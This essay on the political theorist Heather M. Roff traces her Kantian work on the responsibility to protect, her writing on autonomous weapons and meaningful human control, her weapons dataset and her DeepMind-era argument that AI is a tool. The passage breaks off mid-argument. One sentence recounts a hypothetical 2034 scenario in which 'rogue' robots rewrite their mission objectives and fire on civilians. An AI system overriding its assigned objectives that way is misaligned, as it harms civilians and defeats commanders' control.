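# Heather M. Roff: from political theory to the ethics of military AI

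## Kant, humanitarian intervention and the start of her career

Heather M. Roff is an American political theorist who studies the ethics of war. Her early work was on Immanuel Kant and on whether states must use force to stop atrocities abroad. Since the early 2010s she has worked mostly on autonomous weapons and military AI. She helped develop the standard of meaningful human control over weapons, joined the AI company DeepMind and, by her own account, became the primary author of the Pentagon's AI ethics principles.

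The table below follows Roff's curriculum vitae of December 2018, except for the last row. The CV gives only years, so a post that ends in the year another begins may not have overlapped with it.

| Years | Degree or post | Held alongside |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | B.A., political science and classics, University of Arizona | |
| 2005 | M.A., political science, University of Wisconsin, Milwaukee | |
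| 2007 | M.A., political science, University of Colorado at Boulder | |
| 2007–2010 | Part-time instructor, University of Colorado at Boulder | Doctoral study |
| 2010 | Ph.D., political science (political theory), University of Colorado at Boulder | |
| Spring 2011 | Instructor, US Air Force Academy | |
| 2011–2016 | Fellow, Eisenhower Center for Space and Defense Studies, US Air Force Academy | Waterloo, Denver, Oxford, Arizona State |
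| 2011–2012 | Assistant professor, University of Waterloo, Canada | Eisenhower Center |
| 2012–2015 | Visiting professor, then assistant teaching professor, Josef Korbel School, University of Denver | Eisenhower Center |
| 2015–2017 | Senior research fellow, University of Oxford | Arizona State, New America |
| 2015–2017 | Research scientist, Global Security Initiative, Arizona State University | Oxford, New America |
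| 2015–2018 | Nonresident fellow, New America (cybersecurity to 2017, Future of War from 2016) | Oxford, Arizona State, DeepMind |
| 2017–2018 | Senior research scientist, DeepMind | Cambridge, New America |
| 2017–2020 | Associate fellow, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, University of Cambridge | DeepMind, then Johns Hopkins |
| From 2018 | Senior research analyst, Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory | Cambridge, Brookings, Defense Innovation Board |
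| 2018–2019 | Special governmental expert, Defense Innovation Board, US Department of Defense | Johns Hopkins, Brookings |
| 2018–2019 (but see below) | Nonresident fellow, Brookings Institution | Johns Hopkins, Cambridge |
| After August 2023 | Senior research scientist, Center for Naval Analyses (CNA) | |

Short biographies elsewhere match the CV for the two periods when Roff held the most posts at once. HuffPost lists her at Oxford, Arizona State and New America simultaneously, and Government Executive at Johns Hopkins, Cambridge and Brookings. The Brookings dates are less clear. Roff wrote the CV in 2018, so its 2019 end date for the fellowship must have been what she expected at the time, and Brookings still introduced her as a fellow at an event in January 2022. Its profile *Heather M. Roff* now lists her as a former fellow, without dates.

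Roff had joined CNA, a research centre that works for the US Navy and Marine Corps, by the time she gave a podcast interview to the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. The interview is undated, but she discusses Replicator, a programme for cheap, expendable autonomous systems that the Pentagon announced in August 2023, so it took place after that announcement. The interview does not establish when she joined CNA or what post she holds in late 2026.

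### A duty that belongs to nobody

Roff's early work concerns the responsibility to protect (R2P), a doctrine that an international commission formulated in 2001 and UN member states endorsed at their World Summit in 2005. Under R2P, each state must protect its own people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Other states must help it to do so, and if it manifestly fails they must respond, with diplomacy and sanctions where those will work and with military force as a last resort. *RtoP Alive and Well after Libya* (2011), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, credits the commission with recasting sovereignty as contingent rather than absolute.

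That last resort is a problem because the doctrine assigns the duty to respond to "the international community", which has no will of its own and no capacity to act. When nobody intervenes, it is hard to say who has done wrong.

Philosophers have tried to settle the matter by asking what sort of duty this is, and many have used Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties. A perfect duty, such as the duty not to make a promise you intend to break, forbids or requires something definite and allows no exceptions. An imperfect duty requires a person to adopt a goal, such as the happiness of others, but leaves open whom to help and how much. Kant derived the difference from a test, which *Perfect and Imperfect Duty* (2022), an article in *Kantian Review*, states in terms of contradiction. If everyone made false promises, promising would collapse, so nobody can coherently conceive of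 that principle as a universal law. A world where nobody helps anybody is conceivable, but nobody could consistently will it. Kant scholars still argue about how much freedom an imperfect duty leaves. *Kant on Imperfect Duties* defends the looser reading, on which a person may sometimes pass up a chance to help, against "rigorists" who deny it.

R2P does not fit comfortably as either an imperfect or a perfect duty. If intervention is an imperfect duty, a government that did nothing about one genocide can say that it helps elsewhere. Cunliffe (2010) presses this difficulty in *Dangerous duties*, arguing that no specific agent has to carry out such a duty. Ang (2015), in *Kant and the Responsibility to Protect*, accepts that the duty is imperfect but denies that this makes it optional. But if intervention is a perfect duty, every state seems bound to intervene in every case, which no state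 could do.

Roff proposed a solution as early as August 2008, in a conference paper, "A Third Option". She drew on a different part of Kant, his account of right in a state of nature, a condition with no common judge or law. If someone in that condition fences a field, she has a claim to it, but only a provisional one, because when a neighbour disputes it, each is judge in their own case and only force can settle the matter. Her right becomes conclusive once there is a state with laws and courts that bind them both. Roff suggested that duties might be provisional in the same way.

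### The argument for a provisional duty

She developed the idea in two articles, "Kantian Provisional Duties" (2010) and "A Provisional Duty to Intervene" (2011), and then in a book, *Global Justice, Kant and the Responsibility to Protect* (2013). The rough summary of her argument that follows is based on *¿Intervención humanitaria o soberanía popular?* (2016), a long chapter-by-chapter review of the book by Fiorella Tomassini, a Kant scholar in Buenos Aires.

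1. Where no judge can settle disputes, rights are provisional.
2. Duties of justice are the other side of rights, so in that condition they are provisional too. Kant has no such category. Roff, following the philosopher Marcus Willaschek, thinks his system is incomplete without it.
3. States live in a state of nature with one another, since no court or government stands over them with the power to enforce its rulings.
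4. Genocide and the other R2P crimes violate the one right that Kant thought people are born with, the right to external freedom. Protecting people from them is therefore a matter of justice and not of charity.
5. So the duty to intervene is a provisional duty of justice. It is binding now, but while the obstacles last each government has to use its own judgment about who should act, where, when and how.
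6. A provisional duty brings with it a demand for the institutions that would make it conclusive. Kant said that people must leave the state of nature, and Roff applies this to states.
7. States may coerce other states into those institutions.

In the fifth step, Roff responds to Kok-Chor Tan, who classed intervention as an imperfect duty, and to Carla Bagnoli, who classed it as a perfect one. She argues that the duty leaves room for discretion only because there is no judge.

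Much of the argument depends on the seventh step, where Roff knowingly departs from Kant. Kant let individuals force their neighbours into a civil condition, but he did not let states do the same to each other. Roff argues that states may do so by using his notion of a permissive law, which she reads as a principle authorising an otherwise forbidden act in a particular situation. Here that situation is a supreme moral emergency, in which reason tells an agent to act as if the world were ideal, but doing so in the actual world would defeat the whole purpose of morality. She thinks international politics is in this condition on two empirical grounds: most states do not adequately protect their citizens' rights, and no international institution effectively does it for them. Sovereignty, on her view, is a privilege that a state keeps by meeting its obligations to its people, and she estimates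 that about 70 percent of states do not deserve it.

She proposes an ambitious set of institutions. A new body would make public, coercive laws and watch for abuses that might grow into a humanitarian crisis. It would be independent of the United Nations yet under its control, which is hard to picture. The UN would apply the laws and have a military force to carry them out, while an international court would rule on disputes. Together, these institutions could tell a particular state when it was its turn to act.

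The seventh step has a circularity problem. Provisional right is defective because everyone acts on private judgment. But until the new institutions exist, a state acting on its own judgment will have to decide that there is an emergency and that a particular state has forfeited its sovereignty. Kant's individuals face the same problem when they found a state, so it may not defeat the argument, but it is much more dangerous when the parties have armies.

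### Pattison's rival answer

The political theorist James Pattison had made a much simpler proposal, that for the time being the duty to intervene should fall on whichever intervener would be most effective. He had compared four ways of assigning the duty and saw the appeal of giving it to an institution. Roff published a reply to him in the *Journal of Military Ethics* in 2009 and later reviewed his book on the subject for *Global Responsibility to Protect*.

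Roff's own book shows how far apart she and Pattison are. Pattison is a consequentialist who assigns the duty by asking who would do the most good. Roff holds that the logic of justice itself requires institutions, whether or not they also lead to the best outcome. Pattison had doubts about whether they would. He thought that setting up a flawed institution as a step toward a better one was speculative and would leave people unprotected in the meantime.

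Pattison's rule is more useful than a provisional duty when a massacre may begin next week, because it at least identifies who should intervene, while a provisional duty leaves governments to settle that among themselves. But someone still has to judge which state would be most effective, and a government that does not want to intervene can usually find reasons to think another army better suited. A state that is always the most effective may also come to feel that it has done its share, a worry Pattison himself raised. Roff wants an institution to fix these defects, so his proposal looks more like a stopgap within her theory than a refutation of it.

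### What Kant scholars objected to

Howard Williams (2015) reviewed Roff's *Global Justice, Kant and the Responsibility to Protect* for *Kantian Review*. Tomassini's review is more useful here for its detailed objections, two of which concern Kant's own views.

Kant adapts three formulas from Roman law to list the duties of right that people have before any state exists: be an honourable person, harm no one, and enter a condition in which what belongs to each is secure against everyone else. Tomassini points out that these duties rest on reason alone and that nobody is ever excused from them. None of them is provisional, and because the basic duty in a state of nature is to get out of it, there is no room for a list of provisional duties to be held over until conditions improve.

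Tomassini makes a similar complaint about Roff's reading of permissive laws. Roff maintains that Kant always means the same thing by the term. Tomassini grants that a tension between ideal and non-ideal conditions fits his essay *Perpetual Peace*, but she objects that in the *Doctrine of Right* Kant uses the term mainly to explain how anyone can come to own external things at all. That argument is purely normative, so evidence about how badly today's states behave is irrelevant to it.

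Roff has a partial defence against both points. She says in her introduction that she is building Kantian arguments, faithful to the spirit of the philosophy, rather than interpreting the texts strictly. If so, the two points mainly count against calling her arguments "Kantian", and a provisional duty might still be a good idea.

Tomassini's remaining objection is harder to dismiss. Following the German theorist Ingeborg Maus, she argues that Kant protects the sovereignty of states because without it a people cannot govern itself. For Kant, external freedom is the right to live only under laws to which one has consented. An outside power that overrides a people's sovereignty in the name of that people's rights therefore violates those same rights. Kant also forbids, without exception, war as a way of pursuing one's right.

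The objection seems fairly weak against intervention to stop a genocide, since a people being massacred is not governing itself, and a regime that kills its citizens can hardly appeal to their sovereignty. It is much stronger against the claim that some 70 percent of states are open to coercion. Many governments protect rights badly without committing any of the four crimes, and their citizens may well prefer their own flawed institutions to ones that foreigners impose. Roff needs this wider claim to justify building her institutions, though the narrower claim about stopping atrocities would be enough for R2P.

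### Libya and Syria

The book ends with Libya and Syria, which were both in the news while Roff was writing. In March 2011 the UN Security Council authorised force in Libya and invoked R2P, the first time the doctrine's military side was used. Later that year Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa charged that the NATO-led forces had exceeded their mandate to protect civilians, and the consensus broke down. There was no such intervention in Syria. ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organisation, judged that Syria had reached the threshold for one and attributed the hesitation to geopolitics. Roff took up the contrast early, in an October 2011 op-ed written with Bessma Momani for Canada's *Globe and Mail*, "The Tactics of Intervention: Why Syria will Never be Libya".

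Both cases fit her diagnosis, because each party interpreted the duty for itself. In Libya governments intervened, but no authority that all sides accepted could decide how far the mandate went or when the intervention should end. In Syria the same doctrine applied to similar crimes, but governments were free to do nothing.

They give much less support to her remedy. The same governments that disagreed over Libya and Syria would have to set up the new institutions or submit to them. Russia and China have nuclear weapons and Security Council vetoes. A permissive law may authorise other states to coerce them, but none is in a position to try. Pattison's rule does no better with Syria, where it was far from obvious that any intervener would have been effective.

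### Why not send robots?

A more basic question than who should intervene is why a government should sacrifice its own soldiers' lives for strangers. *Humanitarian Intervention as a Duty*, a philosophical defence of R2P, treats this as one of two main objections to the duty, because intervening may demand more personal sacrifice than any obligation can reasonably require.

Roff told the Carnegie Council that this objection led her to robots. She was writing her doctoral thesis and had just finished reading *Wired for War*, a book on military robotics by the political scientist Peter W. Singer (not the moral philosopher of the same name). "Well, why not send robots?" she remembers thinking. "They don't die." If the risk to their troops is all that keeps governments from intervening, robots would remove that excuse.

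On reflection she decided that it was "a terrible argument", because its message to the people under attack would be "you're not really worth human lives". Roff had argued that people are owed protection as a matter of justice, as the equals of their rescuers. Even if the machines work, a government that defends its own citizens with soldiers, but foreigners only with expendable equipment, appears to value its citizens more.

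People facing a massacre would presumably prefer a robot to nobody, and being insulted matters far less than staying alive. Armies also routinely protect their soldiers with armour and distance, and few would call that an insult to the people they defend. So the argument from the message does not show that sending machines is worse than staying away. It is more convincing against the idea that machines would remove the cost objection, because a government that will help only if it loses no lives has not really accepted the duty.

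This account of Roff's change of mind comes from her own recollection more than a decade later, but her publication record fits it. On 6 October 2011, less than three weeks before the Syria piece, she and Momani published another op-ed, "The Morality of Robotic Warfare", in the *National Post*. Her handbook chapter on responsibility and lethal autonomous robots followed in 2013, the same year as the Kant book. In the interview, she describes what came next as opening one can of worms after another. She studied how engineers build robots, took up cybersecurity after noticing how insecure the machines were, and then found that she had to learn about AI to understand what made them "think".

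## Autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

After concluding that robots should not be sent to stop massacres, Roff began to ask what would happen if armies used them anyway. As a visiting professor at Denver, she opened the abstract of *Command Responsibility and Lethal Autonomous Robots* with a story set in 2034, in which several "rogue" American robots rewrite their mission objectives and fire on civilians, and international observers call for war crimes tribunals. Her later work is mostly about what armies would do with robots that follow orders, rather than ones that rebel.

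### The strategic robot problem

In *The Strategic Robot Problem* (2014), an article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, Roff argued that the early debate about killer robots, much of which was over whether a machine could tell a soldier from a civilian, left out most of what happens before anyone fires. A military first has to settle its objectives and decide what to attack to reach them, through a formal targeting process that produces lists of targets. For example, the decision to destroy a bridge behind enemy lines depends on more than a sensor can detect at the bridge, because destroying it may cut off the enemy's supplies or strand the attacker's own troops, who need to cross it next week.

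Roff concluded that drawing up target lists is inherently strategic work, and that commanders who gave it to a machine would undermine their own command structure and make the humans in it redundant. Better sensors would not resolve this objection, since a robot that never mistook a civilian for a soldier would still be deciding how to fight the war. The objection applies only to machines that generate objectives. A missile that searches for a type of radar on a list written by humans is not a strategic robot in this sense.

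Her next argument covers a much wider range of weapons. Just war theory holds that a state may go to war only if the good it can expect is proportionate to the harm. Roff (2015) argued in *Lethal autonomous weapons and jus ad bellum proportionality* that a war waged with autonomous weapons would fail this test even in the clearest case, defence against an unjust aggressor. She reasoned that using them would make peace harder to negotiate and would probably start an arms race that spread the weapons to other states. She also made the case in a Defense One opinion piece, "The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots", warning that such a race would make wars more likely and cause them to escalate more steeply.

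The 2015 essay's conclusion seems too strong. A country facing conquest has a lot to lose by fighting with worse weapons, while the harm Roff weighs against this is diffuse and hard to predict. Also, if the aggressor already uses autonomous weapons, the victim does not start the race by copying them. Ukraine is roughly in this position. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande (2026) judge that Russia has come closest to full autonomy with its V2U drone, while Ukraine routinely uses narrower functions such as automatic target recognition.

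Roff's prediction of an arms race looks more accurate. Bondar and Mande themselves argue that the United States must experiment with autonomy now because Russia is already learning from every engagement. The Pentagon set up a group for autonomous warfare in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal year 2027 included roughly $54 billion for the group.

Roff took her concerns to Geneva, where states discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Her CV lists an invitation to speak as an expert at the April 2015 meeting. According to ASU News' *Are we entering an age of killer robots?*, she testified a year later about the unintended risks of autonomous weapons and where autonomous and semi-autonomous ones already existed. Her CV lists only side events for 2016, so she may have testified at one of those rather than in a formal session.

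Roff granted in the ASU News interview that the weapons can be cheap, that they keep soldiers out of danger, and that they can work underwater or where an enemy jams communications, but she thought the dangers were greater. She listed an arms race, malfunctions, attacks on one's own side, escalation, mass surveillance and human rights abuses, and she expected governments to find it easier to deny what they had done. She thought comparing the weapons to Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, was unhelpful because it distracts from nearer problems, such as systems that are hard to test under combat conditions.

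### Does "select" mean "detect"?

States can hardly regulate autonomous weapons without agreeing on which weapons those are. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets" on its own, even if a person is supervising it and can override it.

In *AI Researcher Heather Roff* (2016), Revathi Kumar's profile for the Future of Life Institute, Roff objects that nobody knows what "select" means here, asking, "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" A weapon detects a target when its sensors pick up something that matches a description humans have given it. Selecting suggests more, perhaps choosing among possible targets or judging that one is worth attacking. Militaries have had autonomous weapons for a long time if detecting is enough, but may have hardly any if it is not. Roff also found the distinction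 between automated weapons, which follow a preset programme, and autonomous ones unclear in many cases.

*So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, concedes that the definition is flawed and unspecific but prefers it to a 2011 British one, which required an autonomous system to understand "higher level intent and direction". Almost nothing a military would want to build could meet that standard. Still, a vague definition seriously weakens a rule, because a government can avoid the rule by saying that its weapon only detects targets.

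The ambiguity has outlasted the systems Roff was studying. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. Bondar and Mande want the new definition to cover both weapons and the software that chooses targets and directs weapons to them. Such software closely resembles the strategic robot in Roff's 2014 article, but she urged caution about building it, while Bondar and Mande want the US military to field it soon.

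### A survey of 284 weapons

Roff thought the debate in Geneva had too few examples. Delegates kept returning to the same two or three systems, such as Israel's Harpy and an American system for shooting down rockets and mortar shells, which made it seem that there was nothing else to worry about. The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for better data on what states already used. Roff built a public dataset, which went online on 30 September 2016. A $136,918 grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology, supported both the dataset and her work on human control.

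The dataset contains 284 systems made by major arms manufacturers in the five largest exporting countries, which were Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany. Roff went through public sources and coded each system on about 20 variables, including navigation, homing, target identification and firing. For each one she recorded only whether the system had the capability. She then combined the answers into three indices:

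- Self-mobility covers a system's ability to move by itself.
- Self-direction concerns the identification of targets.
- Self-determination covers setting goals, planning and communicating.

Most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, but few if any had capabilities for self-determination. Roff saw better target identification, communications and learning as the main trend. She said militaries wanted to give their systems "more things and vaguer tasks", so newer weapons would need more self-determination.

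The Harpy, a small unmanned Israeli aircraft, illustrates what the indices measure. Israel was not among the five countries, so the scores below are not Roff's own. A crew launches the Harpy from a vehicle behind the battle zone. It circles over an area for hours, waits for an air-defence radar to switch on, and then destroys the radar.

| Index | Likely score | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Self-mobility | High | It flies to the area and circles there by itself |
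| Self-direction | High, for one kind of target | It finds radars by their emissions and attacks without asking anyone |
| Self-determination | Very low | It cannot take up a new goal or decide that a radar is not worth attacking |

The Harpy, a standard example of an autonomous weapon, has much the same profile as an ordinary smart missile. It also shows why Roff asked about the word "select". The Harpy detects a particular radar that no human has picked out, but humans decided beforehand that it should attack radars.

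Roff said in HuffPost's *Experts Weigh In On Autonomous Weapons* that the dataset helps people see that autonomy "isn't just binary". The indices do allow for degrees, but each variable underneath them is a yes or a no, which hides important differences. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares the Harpy with the HARM, an American homing missile that also attacks air defences. A human directs the HARM at a target, which it has only a short flight to find. The two weapons would probably get similar marks for homing and target identification, although the Harpy can strike hours after its crew last had any control over it. A yes or no also leaves out how well a capability works, so a missile that identifies tanks correctly half the time gets the same mark as one that is nearly always right.

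Roff's dataset relies on public sources, so it omits secret systems, and manufacturers may exaggerate or conceal what their products can do. Its choice of countries also leaves out some of the most relevant weapons. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a separate survey by a Stockholm peace research institute, includes the Super aEgis II, a South Korean robotic sentry gun, and distinguishes loitering weapons that can engage targets autonomously from those that cannot. Roff's dataset is therefore good evidence that autonomous functions were already common by 2016, but a poor guide to how much control any particular weapon leaves to humans.

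### The paper with Moyes

The other half of the project concerned how much control humans ought to keep. Richard Moyes, who runs the British disarmament group Article 36, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and Roff began working with him in 2014 to define it in more detail. In *Magnifying human confusion*, her 2024 essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania, she recalls that Moyes privately called the phrase a "political concept", meant to get states to negotiate a ban.

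*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Roff and Moyes's briefing for the CCW delegates, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates they should, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. The shooting down of flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014 may be an example of the second problem. *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here*, a Popular Science article on Roff's dataset, raises the possibility that the missile launcher's operator mistook the airliner on the radar for a military transport.

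Roff and Moyes name four elements of control, which they apply to technology in general before turning to weapons.

1. The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It should fail gracefully when something breaks, and its users should be able to find out why it acted as it did.
2. The user has accurate information about the result they want, the technology and the place where they will use it.
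3. A human starts the process while that information is still current, and there is some means of intervening in time.
4. Identifiable people answer for what happens. They know this in advance, so it also affects how they behave.

They then apply these requirements to different stages. Before a war, control depends on how people design, buy and test weapons and train the troops who will use them. Roff and Moyes want engineers to build control in from the start, and point to biologists in the 1970s who halted research on recombinant DNA until they understood the dangers. They doubt that arms makers will do anything similar unless someone outside demands it. After a war, or whenever something has gone wrong, there must be a way to hold people responsible. The law already makes commanders answer for subordinates under their effective control, and Roff and Moyes think it can deal with autonomous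 weapons too, as long as everyone treats them as tools. Roff had suggested comparing them to the dolphins and other marine mammals that navies train to find mines. Handlers who trained these animals badly could be guilty of dereliction of duty.

The strictest requirement applies during the fighting. International humanitarian law requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions to spare civilians. Roff and Moyes infer that a human must make a legal judgment for each attack, at the tactical level, and that a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order. A general's order to clear a region of enemy armour would not be enough. They worry that autonomy will otherwise expand the meaning of "attack" to cover a whole campaign, so that a commander could comply with the law by making a single judgment at the start.

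This is the most useful idea in the paper, but it depends on the word "attack", which the law does not define precisely. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that one attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and that nobody has settled how far apart these may be or how long the attack may last. A single Harpy destroys itself when it strikes, so it never moves on to a second attack. But a commander might launch a dozen to suppress every radar in a province over an afternoon. A single decision may cover the whole launch if it counts as one attack, but if it counts as twelve, nobody has judged most of them individually. The four elements do not settle the matter, because Roff and Moyes leave the question of how much predictability or information is sufficient to political negotiation. With the elements, one can at least ask how much the commander knows about what stands next to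 each radar. The commander can know less the longer the Harpies fly and the wider the area they cover.

### The American standard

The United States preferred the wording of Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In September 2016 Roff and Peter W. Singer, whose book had first made her think about robots, published an op-ed in *Wired* calling on the next president to adopt a policy on autonomous weapons. That December, with support from Canada's defence department, she gave the CCW delegates a paper comparing the American standard with meaningful human control.

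Roff found that the two standards came to much the same thing, and in *Magnifying human confusion* she calls the difference a case of "you say tomato, I say tomato". Under the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, the duties to spare civilians and avoid disproportionate harm bind people, not weapons, and meaningful human control starts from the same premise. US doctrine also distinguishes "positive control", the assurance that forces carry out authorised orders, from "negative control", the prevention of unauthorised use. Roff argued that a commander's legal duties correspond to both.

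Roff later told the Carnegie Council that the American standard is "more tactical" than meaningful human control. The American standard covers whether people engineered the weapon properly and then used it correctly in the moment, whereas meaningful human control also covers what happens after a war.

A larger difference may be how much control each standard requires. Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016) summarises the December paper as calling for serious limits on autonomous weapons and judging learning systems unacceptable because commanders would struggle to know their likely effects. The American phrase does not obviously imply either conclusion. "Appropriate" leaves the level of judgment open, and a military could decide that very little is appropriate when missiles will arrive within seconds. Both standards give the duties to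 the same people, but a government could meet the American one with much less control than Roff and Moyes ask for.

### The quarrel over the loop

Military officials often promise that there will always be a "human in the loop". Roff dislikes the phrase, and told the Carnegie Council that her concept of control never required one. Part of her complaint is that the promise is too easy to keep. Humans will always decide to use these systems, so in some sense a human is always in the loop, and the phrase does not help anyone see what might go wrong. The British defence ministry speaks of the Empty Hangar Problem: nobody expects to open a hangar and find that the aircraft has gone to war by itself.

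Roff prefers to ask how broad the weapon's task is, what the human knows before releasing it, and how much time and distance separate that decision from the use of force. In remarks to the Carnegie Council, she traced the trouble to John Boyd, the American strategist who described decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. She said he set out the idea only in slides. She thinks designers who think about the loop neglect the operator's needs and limits, including how many alerts a person can attend to.

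*Magnifying human confusion* adds that control in her sense consists of rules and processes and has never meant physical control. An archer, for example, does not control an arrow in flight. If control required a person to pull the trigger, an army might have to choose an unguided mortar over a more accurate autonomous weapon that would kill fewer bystanders.

Many others nevertheless take meaningful human control to require a person to make the decision to strike. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), written by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic for the same meeting as the Roff and Moyes paper, describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets without such control. On that definition, no fully autonomous weapon could meet the standard. *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay for the European Society of International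 Law, likewise treats the requirement as a way to limit weapons' autonomy in selecting and engaging targets.

Their case is partly moral and partly legal. The philosopher Peter Asaro, a spokesperson for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, argued in the HuffPost interview that machines are not moral or legal agents in the way humans are, so nobody can justify delegating the authority to kill to them. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control* notes that nobody may be accountable when a weapon behaves unpredictably, and that machines cannot make the qualitative judgments the law demands. It reports that Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks.

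The 2016 paper supports the view that meaningful human control requires a human in the loop more than Roff's later remarks suggest. She and Moyes wrote that they wanted to prevent "an acceptable autonomy" from developing in the identification, selection and attacking of targets. The same month, she told ASU News that states which reserve the decision to kill for human beings "cannot support" autonomous weapons. But she and Moyes also accepted that timely intervention may come from another system or process as well as from a human, and they never required anyone to approve each shot. The paper is probably best read as requiring a human to order and judge every attack, but not to approve everything the weapon does during it. If that counts as being in the loop, meaningful human control does require a human there.

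By 2024 Roff was interpreting her own standard more permissively. In *Magnifying human confusion* she imagines an aircraft that flies to a set of coordinates, assesses the threats it meets, picks a munition, attacks and flies home, and says it could be "completely permissible" under meaningful human control. The aircraft could satisfy the 2016 paper's standard only if all its strikes on one flight count as a single attack that its commander has already judged.

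Roff says she turned to other questions about military AI after 2016. Her December 2018 CV still lists a book on autonomous weapons, *Swipe Right to Kill: Lethal Autonomous Weapons & The Future of War*, as a work in progress, but it does not appear to have been published.

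## DeepMind, Cambridge and Brookings: AI as a tool, not a moral agent

In 2017 Roff joined DeepMind, the London AI company that Google owns. There and over the next two years, she developed the view that any AI, whether in a weapon, a car or anything else, is a tool and can never be a moral agent, meaning a being that can bear responsibility for what it does. This view does not fit easily with one of her own projects, which aimed to make an AI wise.

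### What she did at DeepMind

According to her CV, Roff worked on DeepMind's Ethics & Society team. Legassick and Harding (2017) announced the team on 3 October in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, saying it would help technologists put ethics into practice and help society anticipate and direct the effects of AI. The team had eight staff, and DeepMind hoped to triple that number within a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017).

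Legassick and Harding wrote that all uses of AI should remain under "meaningful human control", a phrase Roff had spent years defining for weapons. They do not name her, so it is unclear whether the wording owes anything to her. She was already working for DeepMind by then. Aspen Ideas' *Heather Roff*, a speaker biography from about June 2017, mentions AI ethics projects for DeepMind and still lists her at Oxford and Arizona State. The University of Colorado Boulder still introduced her as a DeepMind researcher at a conference in April 2018.

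The CV also lists a $200,000 grant from Google DeepMind for "Project Phronemos: Creating a Practically Wise Artificial General Intelligence". An artificial general intelligence would be a system that can do almost any intellectual task a human can. The grant is undated, so Roff may have received it before she joined the staff. There appears to be no public account of what the project produced. The closest thing is a paper she listed as unfinished in 2018, "Artificial Practical Wisdom: A Virtue Ethics Approach to Ethical Artificial Intelligent Agents", which does not seem to have been published. The public record also does not show what else she did for the team or why she left.

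The project's name comes from Aristotle's *phronimos*, the practically wise person. Roff explained in her later Carnegie Council interview that practical wisdom means working out what to do when moral considerations conflict. Aristotle thought that no set of rules could settle this, because the right action depends on the details of a situation, and people learn to read those details only through experience. A doctor with bad news for a frightened patient knows that she should be honest and kind, but she still has to judge how much to say today. Aristotle also distinguished practical wisdom, which requires wanting the right things, from cleverness, the ability to find means to any goal, which even a swindler can have.

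### Why a self-driving car does not face the trolley problem

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Many writers on self-driving cars have asked whom a car should kill in such a case. Roff (2018) argued in *The folly of trolleys*, a Brookings paper, that this question misdescribes what the car is doing. She consulted many of the paper's sources in January 2018, so she probably wrote much of it at DeepMind.

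Roff expected self-driving cars to use something like a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choice under uncertainty. At any moment the world is in some state, such as a particular arrangement of traffic. The car's sensors are imperfect, so it has only a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. It takes an action, the state changes, and new sensor readings update the belief. A policy is a rule that maps beliefs to actions. In reinforcement learning, engineers train the system with a numerical reward, r, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

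r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Roff's own example is a tired academic with a paper to finish. A nap offers the quickest reward, but someone who has been through this often knows that she will get more sleep overall by drinking a coffee, finishing the paper and going to bed early.

The bystander makes one choice and knows what will follow, while the car makes a long series of choices without being certain of the results. Engineers also cannot simply tell a learning system to save the five. They would have to run it through trolley cases hundreds or thousands of times and specify the right answer, which philosophers have not agreed on. Roff compares this to a drone that Carnegie Mellon researchers trained to navigate by letting it crash 11,500 times. Asking the public would not help either, because surveys only measure what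 people think is right.

Roff would rather ask engineers what objectives they give the car, and planners what the cars will do to cities. For example, shops might use the cars to deliver to affluent customers while people in "food deserts", poor areas far from any supermarket, gain nothing.

The philosopher Patrick Lin had defended trolley cases as a way to isolate principles, such as whether numbers matter. Roff is right about how the car works, but Lin is still partly right. A car that gives a cyclist more room may have to move closer to oncoming traffic, which shifts a small risk from the cyclist to the passengers. Its reward function determines how much each person's risk counts on every trip, even if nobody ever crashes. Roff denies that designing such trade-offs brings the trolley problem back. The trade-offs lack the certainty and the single tragic choice of trolley cases, but they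 still raise the question of how much each person's safety should count, which is a large part of what trolley cases are about. Nyholm (2023) notes in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that philosophers still disagree about whether the comparison is useful.

### The argument that responsibility stays with humans

Roff wrote in the trolley paper that it seems absurd to give a car a moral obligation not to kill without interrogating the engineers who chose its objectives. She generalized this claim in *Artificial Intelligence: Power to the People* (2019), the lead essay of a collection in *Ethics & International Affairs*, and expanded on it that autumn in an interview with the Carnegie Council.

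1. An AI system is a mathematical model that finds correlations in data, and data record how things are.
2. Nobody can derive how things ought to be from how they are. Philosophers call this Hume's guillotine, after David Hume.
3. So an AI system cannot determine what is morally right. As Roff puts it, "Math does not morals make."
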